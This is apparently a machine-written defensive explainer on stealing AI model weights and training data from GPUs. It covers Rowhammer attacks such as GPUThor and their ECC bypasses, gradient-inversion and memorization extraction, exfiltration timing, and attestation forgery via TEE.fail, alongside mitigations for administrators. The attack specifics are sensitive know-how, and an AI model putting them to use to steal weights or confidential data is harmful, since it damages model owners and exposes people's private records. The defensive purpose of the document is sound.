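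A thief can therefore use the public base model to put the dump's pages in order. A 2 MB page holds about a million 2-byte weights, and the thief can look for the part of the base model that most resembles them. The match should reveal the page's layer and matrix even if the pages are in random order. *CloakLM* tested its defense only against a search through possible page orders, so the defense may protect a fine-tuned public model much less well than a private one.

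A thief can also use the public weights to fill gaps in the dump. When Al Rafi and colleagues replaced the first two layers of a fine-tuned 12-layer model with those of its base model, accuracy on a question-answering task fell only from 80.1% to 79.1%. With six layers replaced, it fell to 64.6%. A thief could therefore still have a good copy after missing a few pages of memory, but not after missing half the model. In their complete attack, the copy gave the same answer as the victim's model more than 94% of the time. The models tested were much smaller than current language models.

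If a company trained only an adapter, the thief needs only that part of the dump. *Kraken* (2026) notes this for LoRA, the most common kind of adapter. Some companies merge the adapter into the base model before using it, but the thief can still recover the adapter, apart from small rounding errors, by subtracting the base model's public weights from the stolen ones.

For the hypothetical contract-review company, reading the GPU's memory is close to stealing the model, because the design, tokenizer and number format are public and one card holds all the weights. A thief targeting a frontier laboratory with a private design would have none of these advantages.

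### How long the copying takes

At the rate that Lin, Yan and colleagues measured, reading 1 TB takes about 94 minutes. Other methods are faster. *CloakLM* gives a time of 45 seconds to read 48 GB over the link between the card and its host, which is six times as fast. Getting the copy out of the building usually takes longer than reading it from memory.

| What the thief copies | Size | Reading at the measured rate | Sending at 1 gigabit per second | Sending at 10 megabits per second |
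|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with 4.2 million weights | 8.4 MB | 0.05 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Model with 7 billion 2-byte weights | 14 GB | 1.3 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Model with 1 trillion 1-byte weights | 1 TB | 94 minutes | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

A limit on outgoing traffic therefore protects large models well. At 1 megabit per second, transferring 1 TB would take 93 days, and a three-month lead would be over by then. The 14 GB model would take only 31 hours.

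For a small model, a daily limit on outgoing data works better than a limit on transfer speed. If the contract-review company returns 100 reviews an hour at 10 KB each, it sends out 24 MB a day. An allowance of 100 MB a day would leave it plenty of room, and a thief would need at least 140 days to send out the 14 GB model. The thief could shorten this by rounding each weight to half a byte, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat worse. No practical allowance would stop a thief from sending out the adapter, which takes up less than a tenth of a day's allowance.

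These limits work only on servers that the company controls. Another tenant who reads the weights through a shared GPU sends them out from their own container over their own connection, so the victim's traffic does not change. Only the provider could notice or slow the transfer, and it may not stand out because many honest customers also download 14 GB from a rented GPU.

### Training data as it passes through

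A training step of 4 million tokens covers less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token dataset, but fine-tuning sets are small enough to steal from memory. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), researchers trained small language models on 10,000 examples totaling 1.7 to 1.9 million tokens, less than half of one such step. Each run made three passes through the set on a single 6 GB card and took 1.3 to 3.7 hours, so the whole set passed through the card's memory every 26 to 74 minutes.

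The thief can read these examples without special mathematics, because each batch is in memory as token numbers that a public tokenizer turns back into text. But the next batch soon replaces the last one, so the thief has to keep reading throughout one pass to collect them all. The invented company's 5,000 contracts would come to about 80 MB of text, which takes about a minute to send at 10 megabits per second.

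### Text recovered from gradients

A thief who misses the text may still catch the gradients that the software calculated from it. Researchers have studied this mainly for federated learning, in which several organizations train one model together and exchange gradients instead of data. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to produce outputs Y. The gradient for the weights is then

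∇W = Xᵀ ∇Y,

where ∇Y describes how the error changes with the outputs. Each column of ∇W is a weighted sum of the input vectors, and in the first layer each input vector represents a token of the text. The attacker can test every token in the vocabulary to see whether its vector fits into such a sum. Those that fit were probably in the batch.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) builds plausible sentences from these tokens and calculates the gradient each sentence would produce. It then chooses the few sentences whose combined gradients best match the observed one. Results are scored from 0 to 100 by how much of the original word sequence is recovered. With 16 long film reviews mixed into one gradient of a 6-billion-parameter model, SOMP scored 76.4, compared with 31.6 for an earlier method, DAGER. SOMP scored about 90 or more on batches of 16 short texts, and recovered some meaningful text from batches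 of 128 reviews.

Li and Li cut all texts to 512 tokens, so a 4,000-token contract might be much harder to recover. A pretraining step of 4 million tokens would mix about 7,800 texts of that length, roughly sixty times their largest batch. They also did not fully test differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise to the gradients.

Training only an adapter does not hide the text either. *MineGrad* (2026) describes how to recover words from the gradients of LoRA adapters. If the batch contains several texts, the attacker gets the average of the word vectors at each position and looks for the vocabulary words closest to that average. These words probably occurred at that position, but the attacker still has to work out which ones belong to the same text. One recovered text was a person's note about exercise and daily calories.

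A thief who can read all of a GPU's memory has little need to reconstruct training text from gradients, because the text itself is in the same memory during training.

### What the weights reveal about the data

After training, the batches and gradients are gone, but the weights still contain traces of the data, from which a thief can learn roughly what kind of data the owner used. *WARP* (2026) reports a method for estimating the mix of subjects in a fine-tuning set from the change in the weights. Its tests included a small GPT-2 model trained on news articles. The estimate would show a competitor part of how the model was trained, but would not reveal any of the training text.

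A competitor may also be able to find a substitute for the data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched a large public collection for documents that would push the model in the same direction. A news classifier trained on these documents reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with randomly chosen documents and 88% for their expert benchmark. The method made up about two thirds of the difference between random selection and the benchmark without recovering any confidential text. It would probably work less well for data unlike anything on the public web, such as contracts that lawyers have annotated in their own way.

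Models also memorize some texts word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%. That is a demanding test, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reach only 0.5%. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely. It produced nearly the whole first Harry Potter novel when given only the opening words.

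A private contract is harder to recover from stolen weights than a famous novel, which many websites quote and copy. The thief also has to guess how the contract begins, although standard opening clauses make that easier. With the weights in hand, the thief can make as many guesses as they like without the owner noticing.

An attacker can avoid guessing by comparing the stolen model with its public base. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that starts from a deliberately vague prompt and favors words that fine-tuning has made more likely. Suppose the public model gives a client's name a 1% chance of coming next and the fine-tuned model gives it 10%, while both give "the" 30%. In a simple version of the method, the attacker multiplies each word's fine-tuned probability by the ratio of that probability to the public model's. The name then scores 100 and "the" scores 30,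 so the name ranks first.

The method recovered facts that the researchers had planted in narrowly fine-tuned models. It also revealed a fictional person invented and reused by the AI system that wrote the training texts. The method needs only the two models' word probabilities, which a thief with the weights can calculate on their own hardware. The experiments do not show how often it would reveal a real client's details, but a company that fine-tunes on confidential documents should assume that it sometimes could. Replacing names, prices and account numbers with placeholders before training keeps them out of the batches, gradients and weights.

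## Which settings stop bit-flip attacks

No setting on current GPUs stops every bit-flip attack, and NVIDIA's advice has changed as the attacks have improved. In July 2025 it urged customers to turn on error correction (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to detect and repair flips. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA pointed out that *GPUHammer* itself had found that ECC stopped the attack it presented.

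*GPUThor* then overcame ECC, and NVIDIA issued a second notice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as a complete defense. It also tells customers to use the IOMMU, watch for memory errors, review who shares each GPU and choose data-center cards where security matters most.

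### Identify the card and its memory

NVIDIA's status tool, nvidia-smi, shows a card's model, and the data sheet for that model gives the memory type. The RTX A6000, a vulnerable Ampere card, is easy to confuse with the RTX 6000 Ada, which belongs to the next generation.

Lin, Qu and colleagues tried *GPUThor* on a wider range of cards than anyone before them. The table combines their results with the RTX 3060 from *GeForge*:

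| Memory | Cards with bit flips | Cards on which *GPUThor* caused none |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere generation | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000; RTX 3060 | A10, laptop RTX 3080 |
| GDDR6, Ada generation | – | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 |
| GDDR6X | – | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | – | A30 |

A blank entry in the middle column doesn't prove that a card is safe, because Lin, Qu and colleagues searched only 1 GB on each card in the last column. That would have been enough to reveal a card as weak as the four RTX A-series cards, which had at least 72,000 flips per gigabyte. But the search would probably have found nothing on a card with one weak memory cell in every ten gigabytes, and an attacker needs only one in the right place.

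They had also tuned their method to the Ampere cards' memory. Other memory chips may have different built-in defenses, and a method tuned to those defenses might work. *GPUThor* found 57,247 flips on the A6000, where *GPUHammer* had found only eight in four banks. According to *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026), *GDDRHammer* failed on the Ada cards because its researchers had not reverse-engineered the newer memory. HBM does not guarantee protection either, since Lin, Qu and colleagues cite a 2023 laboratory study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips.

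TechSpot's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control* lists Ada cards as vulnerable to *GDDRHammer*, which contradicts the tests by Hu and colleagues. The fairest description of an A10 or L4 is "no known flips".

Two cards of the same model may differ in their risk from bit-flip attacks. NVIDIA said in a 2025 notice that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform, the design and the settings (quoted in The Hacker News, *GPUHammer new RowHammer attack variant*, 2025). The A6000 in the *GPUThor* tests had Samsung memory, but the memory maker could not be identified on the rented cards.

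### Switch on ECC

A simple error-correcting code (ECC) could store every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

- If one bit of 0000 flips, the memory finds 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory repairs it correctly.
- If two bits flip, it finds 0011, which is equally close to both. The memory can report an error but cannot repair it.
- If three bits flip, it finds 0111, which looks like 1111 with a single error. The memory "repairs" it to 1111, and the 0 has become a 1.

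Real ECC has the same limits but uses far fewer extra bits. NVIDIA does not publish its method, but Lin, Qu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that on GDDR6 cards one extra byte protects every 16 bytes.

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card, and Lin, Qu and colleagues put the loss of speed at up to 10%. The invented contract-review company would hardly notice the lost memory on a 48 GB card, but the loss matters more on small cards. A 16 GB A4000 that holds a 14 GB model has 2 GB left for users' text, and ECC halves that. At 512 KB per token, the limit falls from about 3,800 tokens to about 1,900, and one of the company's 4,000-token contracts would not fit within either limit.

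An administrator can check the ECC setting with the command "nvidia-smi -q -d ECC". According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards that have ECC inside the memory chips use it automatically. Among consumer cards, Notebookcheck found an ECC switch in the driver for the RTX 3090 Ti and 4090 but not for the 5090.

Cloud customers often cannot follow NVIDIA's advice because some providers leave ECC off and, as Lin, Qu and colleagues found, may not let customers turn it on. These customers have to ask the provider to enable it or rent a different card.

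ECC stopped all four attacks that came before *GPUThor*, because two of their flips almost never fell in the same 16 bytes. If flips land at random, the expected number of such double flips is roughly

double flips per gigabyte ≈ F² ÷ (2 × 67 million),

where F is the number of flips per gigabyte and 67 million is the number of 16-byte groups in a gigabyte. Hu and colleagues found 758 flips per gigabyte in four banks of one A6000. At that rate, an attacker could expect only 0.2 double flips on the whole 48 GB card. But because the number grows with the square of F, an attack that causes a hundred times as many flips causes ten thousand times as many double flips.

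### How GPUThor gets past ECC

Rowhammer attacks on GPUs must also access decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in defense. Earlier attacks accessed the decoys as often as the rows next to their target. *GPUThor* concentrates on the rows next to the target and activates them 6.6 times as often as *GPUHammer* did.

Lin, Qu and colleagues tested four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off, spending 24 hours on each of four banks per card. They also measured how long a complete takeover of the host would take with the old and new methods, including the search for a suitable flip:

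| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips found | Triple flips found | Takeover with the *GPUHammer* method | Takeover with *GPUThor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

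There were 387 double flips and two triple flips in total. On the A5000, where the four banks hold a quarter of a gigabyte, the formula predicts about 265 double flips, not far from the 306 observed.

When Lin, Qu and colleagues ran both methods on the same cards, *GPUThor* produced 2,602 times as many flips as *GPUHammer* on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000. The often-repeated figure of 23,500 times compares *GPUThor* on an A5000 with *GPUHammer* on an A6000. The search times in the last column matter more to a defender. A provider could disrupt an attacker by moving tenants between cards when the search took most of a day, but this is nearly useless against a search that takes about a minute.

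The team then switched on ECC on the A6000, the only one of the four cards they owned. Over four bank-days of attack, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, or about one an hour. They estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000. CyberInsider (2026) and other news reports from August give a rate of one every two hours for the A6000, which apparently comes from an earlier version of the paper that counted 11 errors in a single bank.

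On these cards, each such error stops every program and leaves the GPU unusable until a reset. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud machines found, a persistent attacker could keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 marked itself as eligible for replacement after the ninth error in one bank, which occurred within 18 hours. Lin, Qu and colleagues note that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a new card under warranty.

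ECC did not prevent a takeover either. The team found two ways to turn errors in a page table into control of the host:

- In a double flip, ECC detects the error, but the GPU goes on running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops the program. During that time, the program can use the corrupted page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this.
- In a triple flip, ECC mistakes the error for a single flip and changes a fourth bit while "repairing" it. The program keeps running, so the attacker has as much time as they need. The team found one such flip in the four banks, and it was suitable.

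Finding suitable bit flips took about four days, and the attack then gained access to memory in less than two minutes. Nobody else used the GPU during the test, and the attacker could predict where the driver would place the page tables. Other tenants' programs would make the placement harder to predict, and the team did not demonstrate the takeover on a shared card with ECC on.

Press accounts have both overstated and understated this result. The team could switch on ECC only on the A6000, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards. The current paper reports full administrative control of the host, although Root (2026), writing for the security company Kaspersky, argues that the researchers did not demonstrate that they could run their own code.

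ECC is still worth its overhead on a GDDR6 card. It blocks the older attacks completely, and on the A6000 it lengthens *GPUThor*'s preparation from about a minute to four days.

### Check the IOMMU

The IOMMU protects the host's memory but not the GPU's, so whether it helps depends on what the attacker does next:

| Attack | Works with ECC on? | Works with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of weights (*GPUHammer*) | No | Yes |
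| Reading all GPU memory (*GPUBreach*, *GDDRHammer*, *GeForge*) | No | Yes |
| Control of the host (*GDDRHammer*, *GeForge*) | No | No |
| Control of the host (*GPUBreach*) | No | Yes |
| Crashing the card (*GPUThor*) | Yes | Yes |
| Control of the host through a double flip (*GPUThor*) | Yes | No |
| Control of the host through a triple flip (*GPUThor*) | Yes | Yes |

With the IOMMU off, the double-flip attack has 10 milliseconds to gain control of the host and needs less than one, and the attacker keeps that control after the GPU program crashes. The team assumed that the attacker already knew where the operating system kept certain data. With the IOMMU on, only the much rarer triple flip gave control of the host in their tests.

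The IOMMU therefore closes the easier of *GPUThor*'s two routes, but it may not be on by default. Lin, Qu and colleagues describe an inactive IOMMU as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. OSG advises administrators to confirm that the IOMMU is restricting the GPU. Checking only whether it is on can mislead, because Linux has a mode in which the IOMMU is on but gives the host's own devices access to all of main memory.

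A model in GPU memory may still be partly exposed even when the IOMMU blocks a takeover. At the card-to-host transfer rate given in *CloakLM*, an attacker could copy about 11 MB in 10 milliseconds. That is less than a thousandth of a 14 GB model, but enough to cover a small 8.4 MB adapter. Lin, Qu and colleagues did not try this, and the attacker would need to know exactly where the adapter was.

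### Update the driver

Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness in memory that a driver update cannot repair. According to OSG, an update alone does not fully solve the problem, and The Next Web reports that no patch exists and that the researchers consider one impossible without new hardware.

A driver update could still block part of an attack. The triple-flip takeover gets past the IOMMU by using a driver weakness that *GPUBreach* describes. If NVIDIA has since fixed that weakness, the attacker would still control the GPU's memory but need another way to reach the rest of the host. The 10-millisecond delay after a double flip depends on how the driver responds to errors. NVIDIA might be able to shorten it, but the driver would have to react in under a millisecond to stop the demonstrated attack.

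Updates also make monitoring more reliable. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page describes H100 cards that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors in their on-chip memory, the largest number that 64 bits can hold. A calculation error produced this count, which would have set off any alarm that relied on it, even on healthy cards. Driver version 570.124.06 fixed the problem.

### Restrict who may run code on the card

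All the attacks need a program that runs on the GPU, so keeping untrusted programs off it is the only setting that blocks every attack, including those nobody has published yet. *GPUThor* advises against sharing a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust each other and recommends restricting untrusted GPU programs. The first rule keeps out other tenants' programs, but the second is harder to follow because much of the software on an AI server comes from outside the company.

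Anyone who can start a container, install a package or submit a training script can choose which GPU programs run. A downloaded model can also introduce GPU programs if it comes with its own code, as many do, or uses a file format that can run code when opened. A file that contains only weights is just data. A company can accept data-only formats and test anything else on a separate machine that holds no valuable model.

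AI agents that write and run their own programs need the same caution. They can usually run those programs on a machine without a GPU, even if the model that directs them runs on a GPU. The company then only has to give GPU access to the few tasks that need it.

This setting does not protect the company from people who already have access, or from anyone who steals their passwords. If a company cannot check every server at once, OSG recommends starting with shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines where users can run any GPU program. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to publish their attack code on November 15, 2026, so defenders should assume that attackers no longer need to develop *GPUThor* themselves.

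### Watch the error counts

With ECC on, the GPU counts the errors it repairs, and a Rowhammer attack produces a great many of them. Without ECC, there is nothing to count. NVIDIA recommends watching for repaired errors, errors that ECC detects but cannot repair, unexpected resets and the replacement of damaged rows. These signs are useful in different ways:

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
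|---|---|---|
| Repaired errors | The search for weak cells | Much of a long attack, because the counter becomes unreliable |
| Errors detected but not repaired | Attempts to crash the card, or a double-flip attack | Triple flips; the warning may come after a takeover |
| Replaced rows | Repeated double flips | Triple flips |
| Unexpected resets | A crash, whatever its cause | Attacks that leave the card running |

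The count of repaired errors gives the earliest warning, but Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. *GPUThor* flipped about 1,500 bits an hour on the A6000 under the most effective conditions. If ECC repaired and counted each of these once, the counter could stall within a few hours. An administrator who checked it once a week might see a high but steady count and conclude that the errors had stopped.

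A company should therefore record the count every few minutes and set an alarm for a sudden rise, such as ten new errors in an hour on a card that normally has none. At 1,500 errors an hour, the count would reach ten in under a minute, so the delay would depend mainly on how often the company reads the counter. The threshold is only an example, because healthy cards differ. NVIDIA's guide to memory errors deals mainly with unrepaired errors in HBM and doesn't cover repaired ones, so companies have to establish what is normal for their own cards.

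A patient attacker can prepare without causing unrepaired errors by finding the bits of a double or triple flip separately, as Lin, Qu and colleagues did during their four days of preparation. The search still causes single flips, which ECC repairs and counts. The GPU also counts a triple flip as one repaired error, although The Next Web writes that a triple flip leaves no trace. That trace is easy to miss because nothing distinguishes it from genuine repairs.

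Attackers can use an ordinary program to read the same count through nvidia-smi and learn that a flip has occurred. Hiding the count would not help much, because a program also takes measurably longer to finish when ECC has repaired an error.

A rise in errors can also mean a card is wearing out. If the errors start when a particular user's program starts, and move with that program to another card, an attack is much more likely. The company should stop the program, record who started it and move its own model to a different card. If the IOMMU was off, the company should also replace any passwords and keys on that machine, since an attacker may have gained control of the host before the GPU crashed.

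### Fixes in future hardware

NVIDIA says that error containment, a feature of its A100 and later data-center cards, stops only the affected program after an unrepaired error, so one tenant should not be able to crash all the others. Some Blackwell cards can also replace a whole memory channel when a bank runs out of spare rows. Lin, Qu and colleagues expect these replacements to slow double-flip attacks but not prevent them.

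The researchers warn that a triple flip could still lead to a takeover on an A100, because its ECC has the same limits. An attacker would first have to flip bits in HBM, and the researchers saw no flips on the HBM card they tested. GDDR7 and recent HBM add ECC inside the memory chips, but other researchers have flipped bits in DDR5, the main memory of current servers, despite similar protection. ECC inside the chip also hides some errors from the GPU, so administrators could lose their earliest warning.

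Per-row activation counting prevents the flips more directly. The memory counts each row's activations and refreshes the neighboring rows before the count is high enough to flip a bit in them. The weakest cell in the *GPUThor* tests flipped after about 12,300 activations, and the attack reached about 110,000 between two regular refreshes. A defense would therefore have to act at a count well below 12,300, and below about 6,000 if the attacker can activate the rows on both sides of the target. Current GDDR6 cards track only some of the busiest rows, so attackers can evade the tracking by activating decoy rows. A related method, refresh management, gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is very busy. Some GDDR6X chips already use it, which may explain why the RTX 4090 had no flips.

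Designers can also protect the page table, the data that matters most to an attacker. In an integrity-checked page table, the hardware uses a secret key to calculate a short check value, which it stores with the entries. When the GPU uses an entry, it recalculates the value and rejects the entry if the two values don't match. An attacker who flips bits in the entry cannot produce the matching value without the key. This would stop attackers from using flipped bits in the page table to reach another tenant's memory, but a flip in a model's weights could still ruin its answers.

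Stronger ECC could repair several flips at once and protect both weights and page tables, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. Lin, Qu and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured the overhead of the newer defenses on GPUs. All of them require hardware changes, so a company that buys GDDR6 cards today will probably depend on the current settings for as long as it keeps the cards.

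## What confidential computing protects and where it has failed

Even if no untrusted program can run on a GPU, a cloud provider's administrators can normally read a customer's weights from the host, and so can an intruder who takes over the hypervisor. Confidential computing is meant to block both. It runs a job inside a hardware-isolated environment, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and gives the customer signed evidence (attestation) of the hardware and software in use. Researchers have forged that evidence with cheap devices fitted inside a server, so confidential computing protects much better against a remote intruder than against someone who can open the machine.

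### A protected job from start to finish

Suppose the contract-review company wants to run its 14 GB model on a rented GPU without showing it to the provider. It encrypts the weights file, stores it in the cloud and keeps the decryption key on its own server.

The job begins in a confidential virtual machine, which requires a server processor that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPU protection does not work without one. The processor encrypts each such machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never has, so the hypervisor, the provider's administrators and other tenants can access only encrypted data. The company still has to trust the processor's maker and everything inside its own virtual machine, where a support technician with an account could read the model.

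The provider then assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine. In the modes NVIDIA (2025) describes in its white paper on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, virtual machines never share a card, so no other tenant can run a program on it. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 by reading about 4.2 million register addresses from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, and NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. An administrator therefore cannot read the card's protected memory from the host, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

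Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties calculate the same number without sending it. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different channels and directions. All data between them passes through a staging area that the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first. Both sides also count messages so that the receiver can reject an old one that the host has recorded and resent. These measures protect the data from anyone tapping the connection between processor and GPU, as long as NVIDIA's driver does its part correctly.

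The next step is attestation, which should expose a provider that substitutes a fake GPU, outdated firmware or altered software. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this key with fingerprints of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report. A verifier program checks the signature and the chain of certificates leading up to NVIDIA's own, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It also compares the firmware's fingerprints with reference values NVIDIA publishes. The processor signs a similar report about the software the virtual machine loaded. The customer has to trust NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD, to have kept the signing keys safe.

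In the setup Gu and colleagues examined, the verifier runs inside the virtual machine, and the user then chooses whether to let the GPU start work. This check gives no protection if someone else controls that machine. The company's key server should therefore check both reports itself and send the decryption key only if they pass. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this sequence and offers a remote service that checks the two reports together. If a check fails, the provider has only an encrypted file. The company must still trust whoever runs the key server and the attestation service.

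Once it has the key, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted channel. Attestation normally happens only at startup, so it does not slow the model's answers, but it would not reveal a later break-in. When the job ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see it again. The provider can still switch the machine off at any time, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

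Lin, Yan and colleagues list the effect of *GPUBreach* under confidential computing as unknown. Another tenant could not start the attack in these modes, but a malicious package inside the company's own virtual machine might be able to. The company should therefore keep ECC on.

### What each GPU generation encrypts

On most cards, data in GPU memory stays unencrypted even in confidential mode, and a firewall on the chip blocks the host from accessing it.

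| GPU and mode | Traffic to the host | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used | Unencrypted, behind the firewall |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, behind the firewall |
| Blackwell B200 and B300, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Apparently as on Hopper |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used | Encrypted between GPU and memory chips |
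| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The entry for B200 memory is uncertain because published descriptions conflict. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but its list of encrypted paths does not include the one between the GPU and its HBM. For Vera Rubin, the newest generation, NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect the links and memory of a whole rack, which could mean encryption or a firewall.

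Unencrypted HBM is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues say that opening the package would probably destroy the chip. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its memory but cannot yet change the encryption key during a job. It probably uses encryption because its memory chips are separate from the processor, on the circuit board, where they are easier to reach.

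The links on Hopper, which NVIDIA left unencrypted to improve performance, matter more. Weights often cross them during training, so someone with a probe inside the server could in principle collect the model. Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt its links, but this works only with suitable software. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a customer found that the links did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Support came later, and a user in the thread confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver version 590.

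### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues intercepted six kinds of traffic between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but not their headers, which include sequence numbers and queue positions. A malicious host can therefore see when the driver sends commands. It may also be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them by changing the markers that determine which message each side reads next.

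On another path, large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal how much data was moving. The signals that confirm a memory wipe were also unprotected. Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences.

The researchers did not recover weights or prompts, but they could not fully examine the path that carries both, because it runs through closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. They inferred from the keys this path uses that the data is probably encrypted. The leaks they did find are closer to a side channel, from which a host could learn when the model is busy and perhaps something about its design. Confidential mode closes one older side channel by disabling the GPU's performance counters. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has systematically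 studied what a language model's memory accesses reveal inside confidential computing environments.

### Measured slowdowns

Confidential mode slows communication but hardly affects the speed of the GPU's arithmetic. The overall slowdown therefore depends on how often the software sends the GPU instructions and how much data moves between GPUs.

| Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
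| One H100 | Serving models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 11.5–20.2% |
| One B200, standard software | Serving | 35–39% |
| One B200, tuned software | Serving | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | Serving the same model | About 3% |
| B300s | Serving a 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

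The H100 result comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a lower range for the H100, 4 to 8% under specific conditions. The B200 results are from Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, and the B300 results are from NVIDIA. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its fourteen throughput measurements average 96.1%.

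Asad and Grunseid trace the 35–39% loss on a single card to the way the standard software copies each new token back from the GPU. Normally other work continues during the copy, but confidential mode makes the software wait until it finishes. Confidential mode also adds about 12 microseconds to each command that starts a calculation on the GPU, because the command has to go through an encrypted channel. In their test, producing each token took about 181 such commands. Sending them one at a time took 6.4 milliseconds with protection on and 2.6 without it. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and started it with a single command, the times were 2.59 and 2.50 milliseconds, a difference of 4%. In real serving, reducing the loss below 1% required both this recording and patches to the serving software.

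The overhead in training is harder to remove with software, because nearly all of it comes from encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Long prompts with short answers also add more overhead when a model is spread over several cards. The contract-review company has such prompts, but its model fits on one card, so there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. The company would lose about 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB of memory, which is negligible. Loading the model at the measured 10 GB per second would take about 1.4 seconds.

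A single bad measurement can mislead a buyer. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% performance loss when the real loss was 2%, because an earlier job had left the GPU in an abnormal state. They restarted the system before every later test.

### TEE.fail and its successors

Attestation is reliable only if the keys that sign it stay secret. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such a key from an Intel server. The attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data that passes through. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the researchers' work, puts the equipment cost at under $1,000.

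The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. An eavesdropper can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues worked out the processor's signing key by watching which values repeated while it signed something. The machine passed Intel's checks as fully up to date.

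With that key, the attacker can sign a false report for a virtual machine that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues then presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work on an unprotected GPU. They did not need to break the GPU's key or read its memory. A customer's key server would have accepted the two reports and sent the attacker the decryption key for the weights.

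*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. A dishonest provider already has that control, but an outside hacker would have to compromise the operating system and gain physical access to the server.

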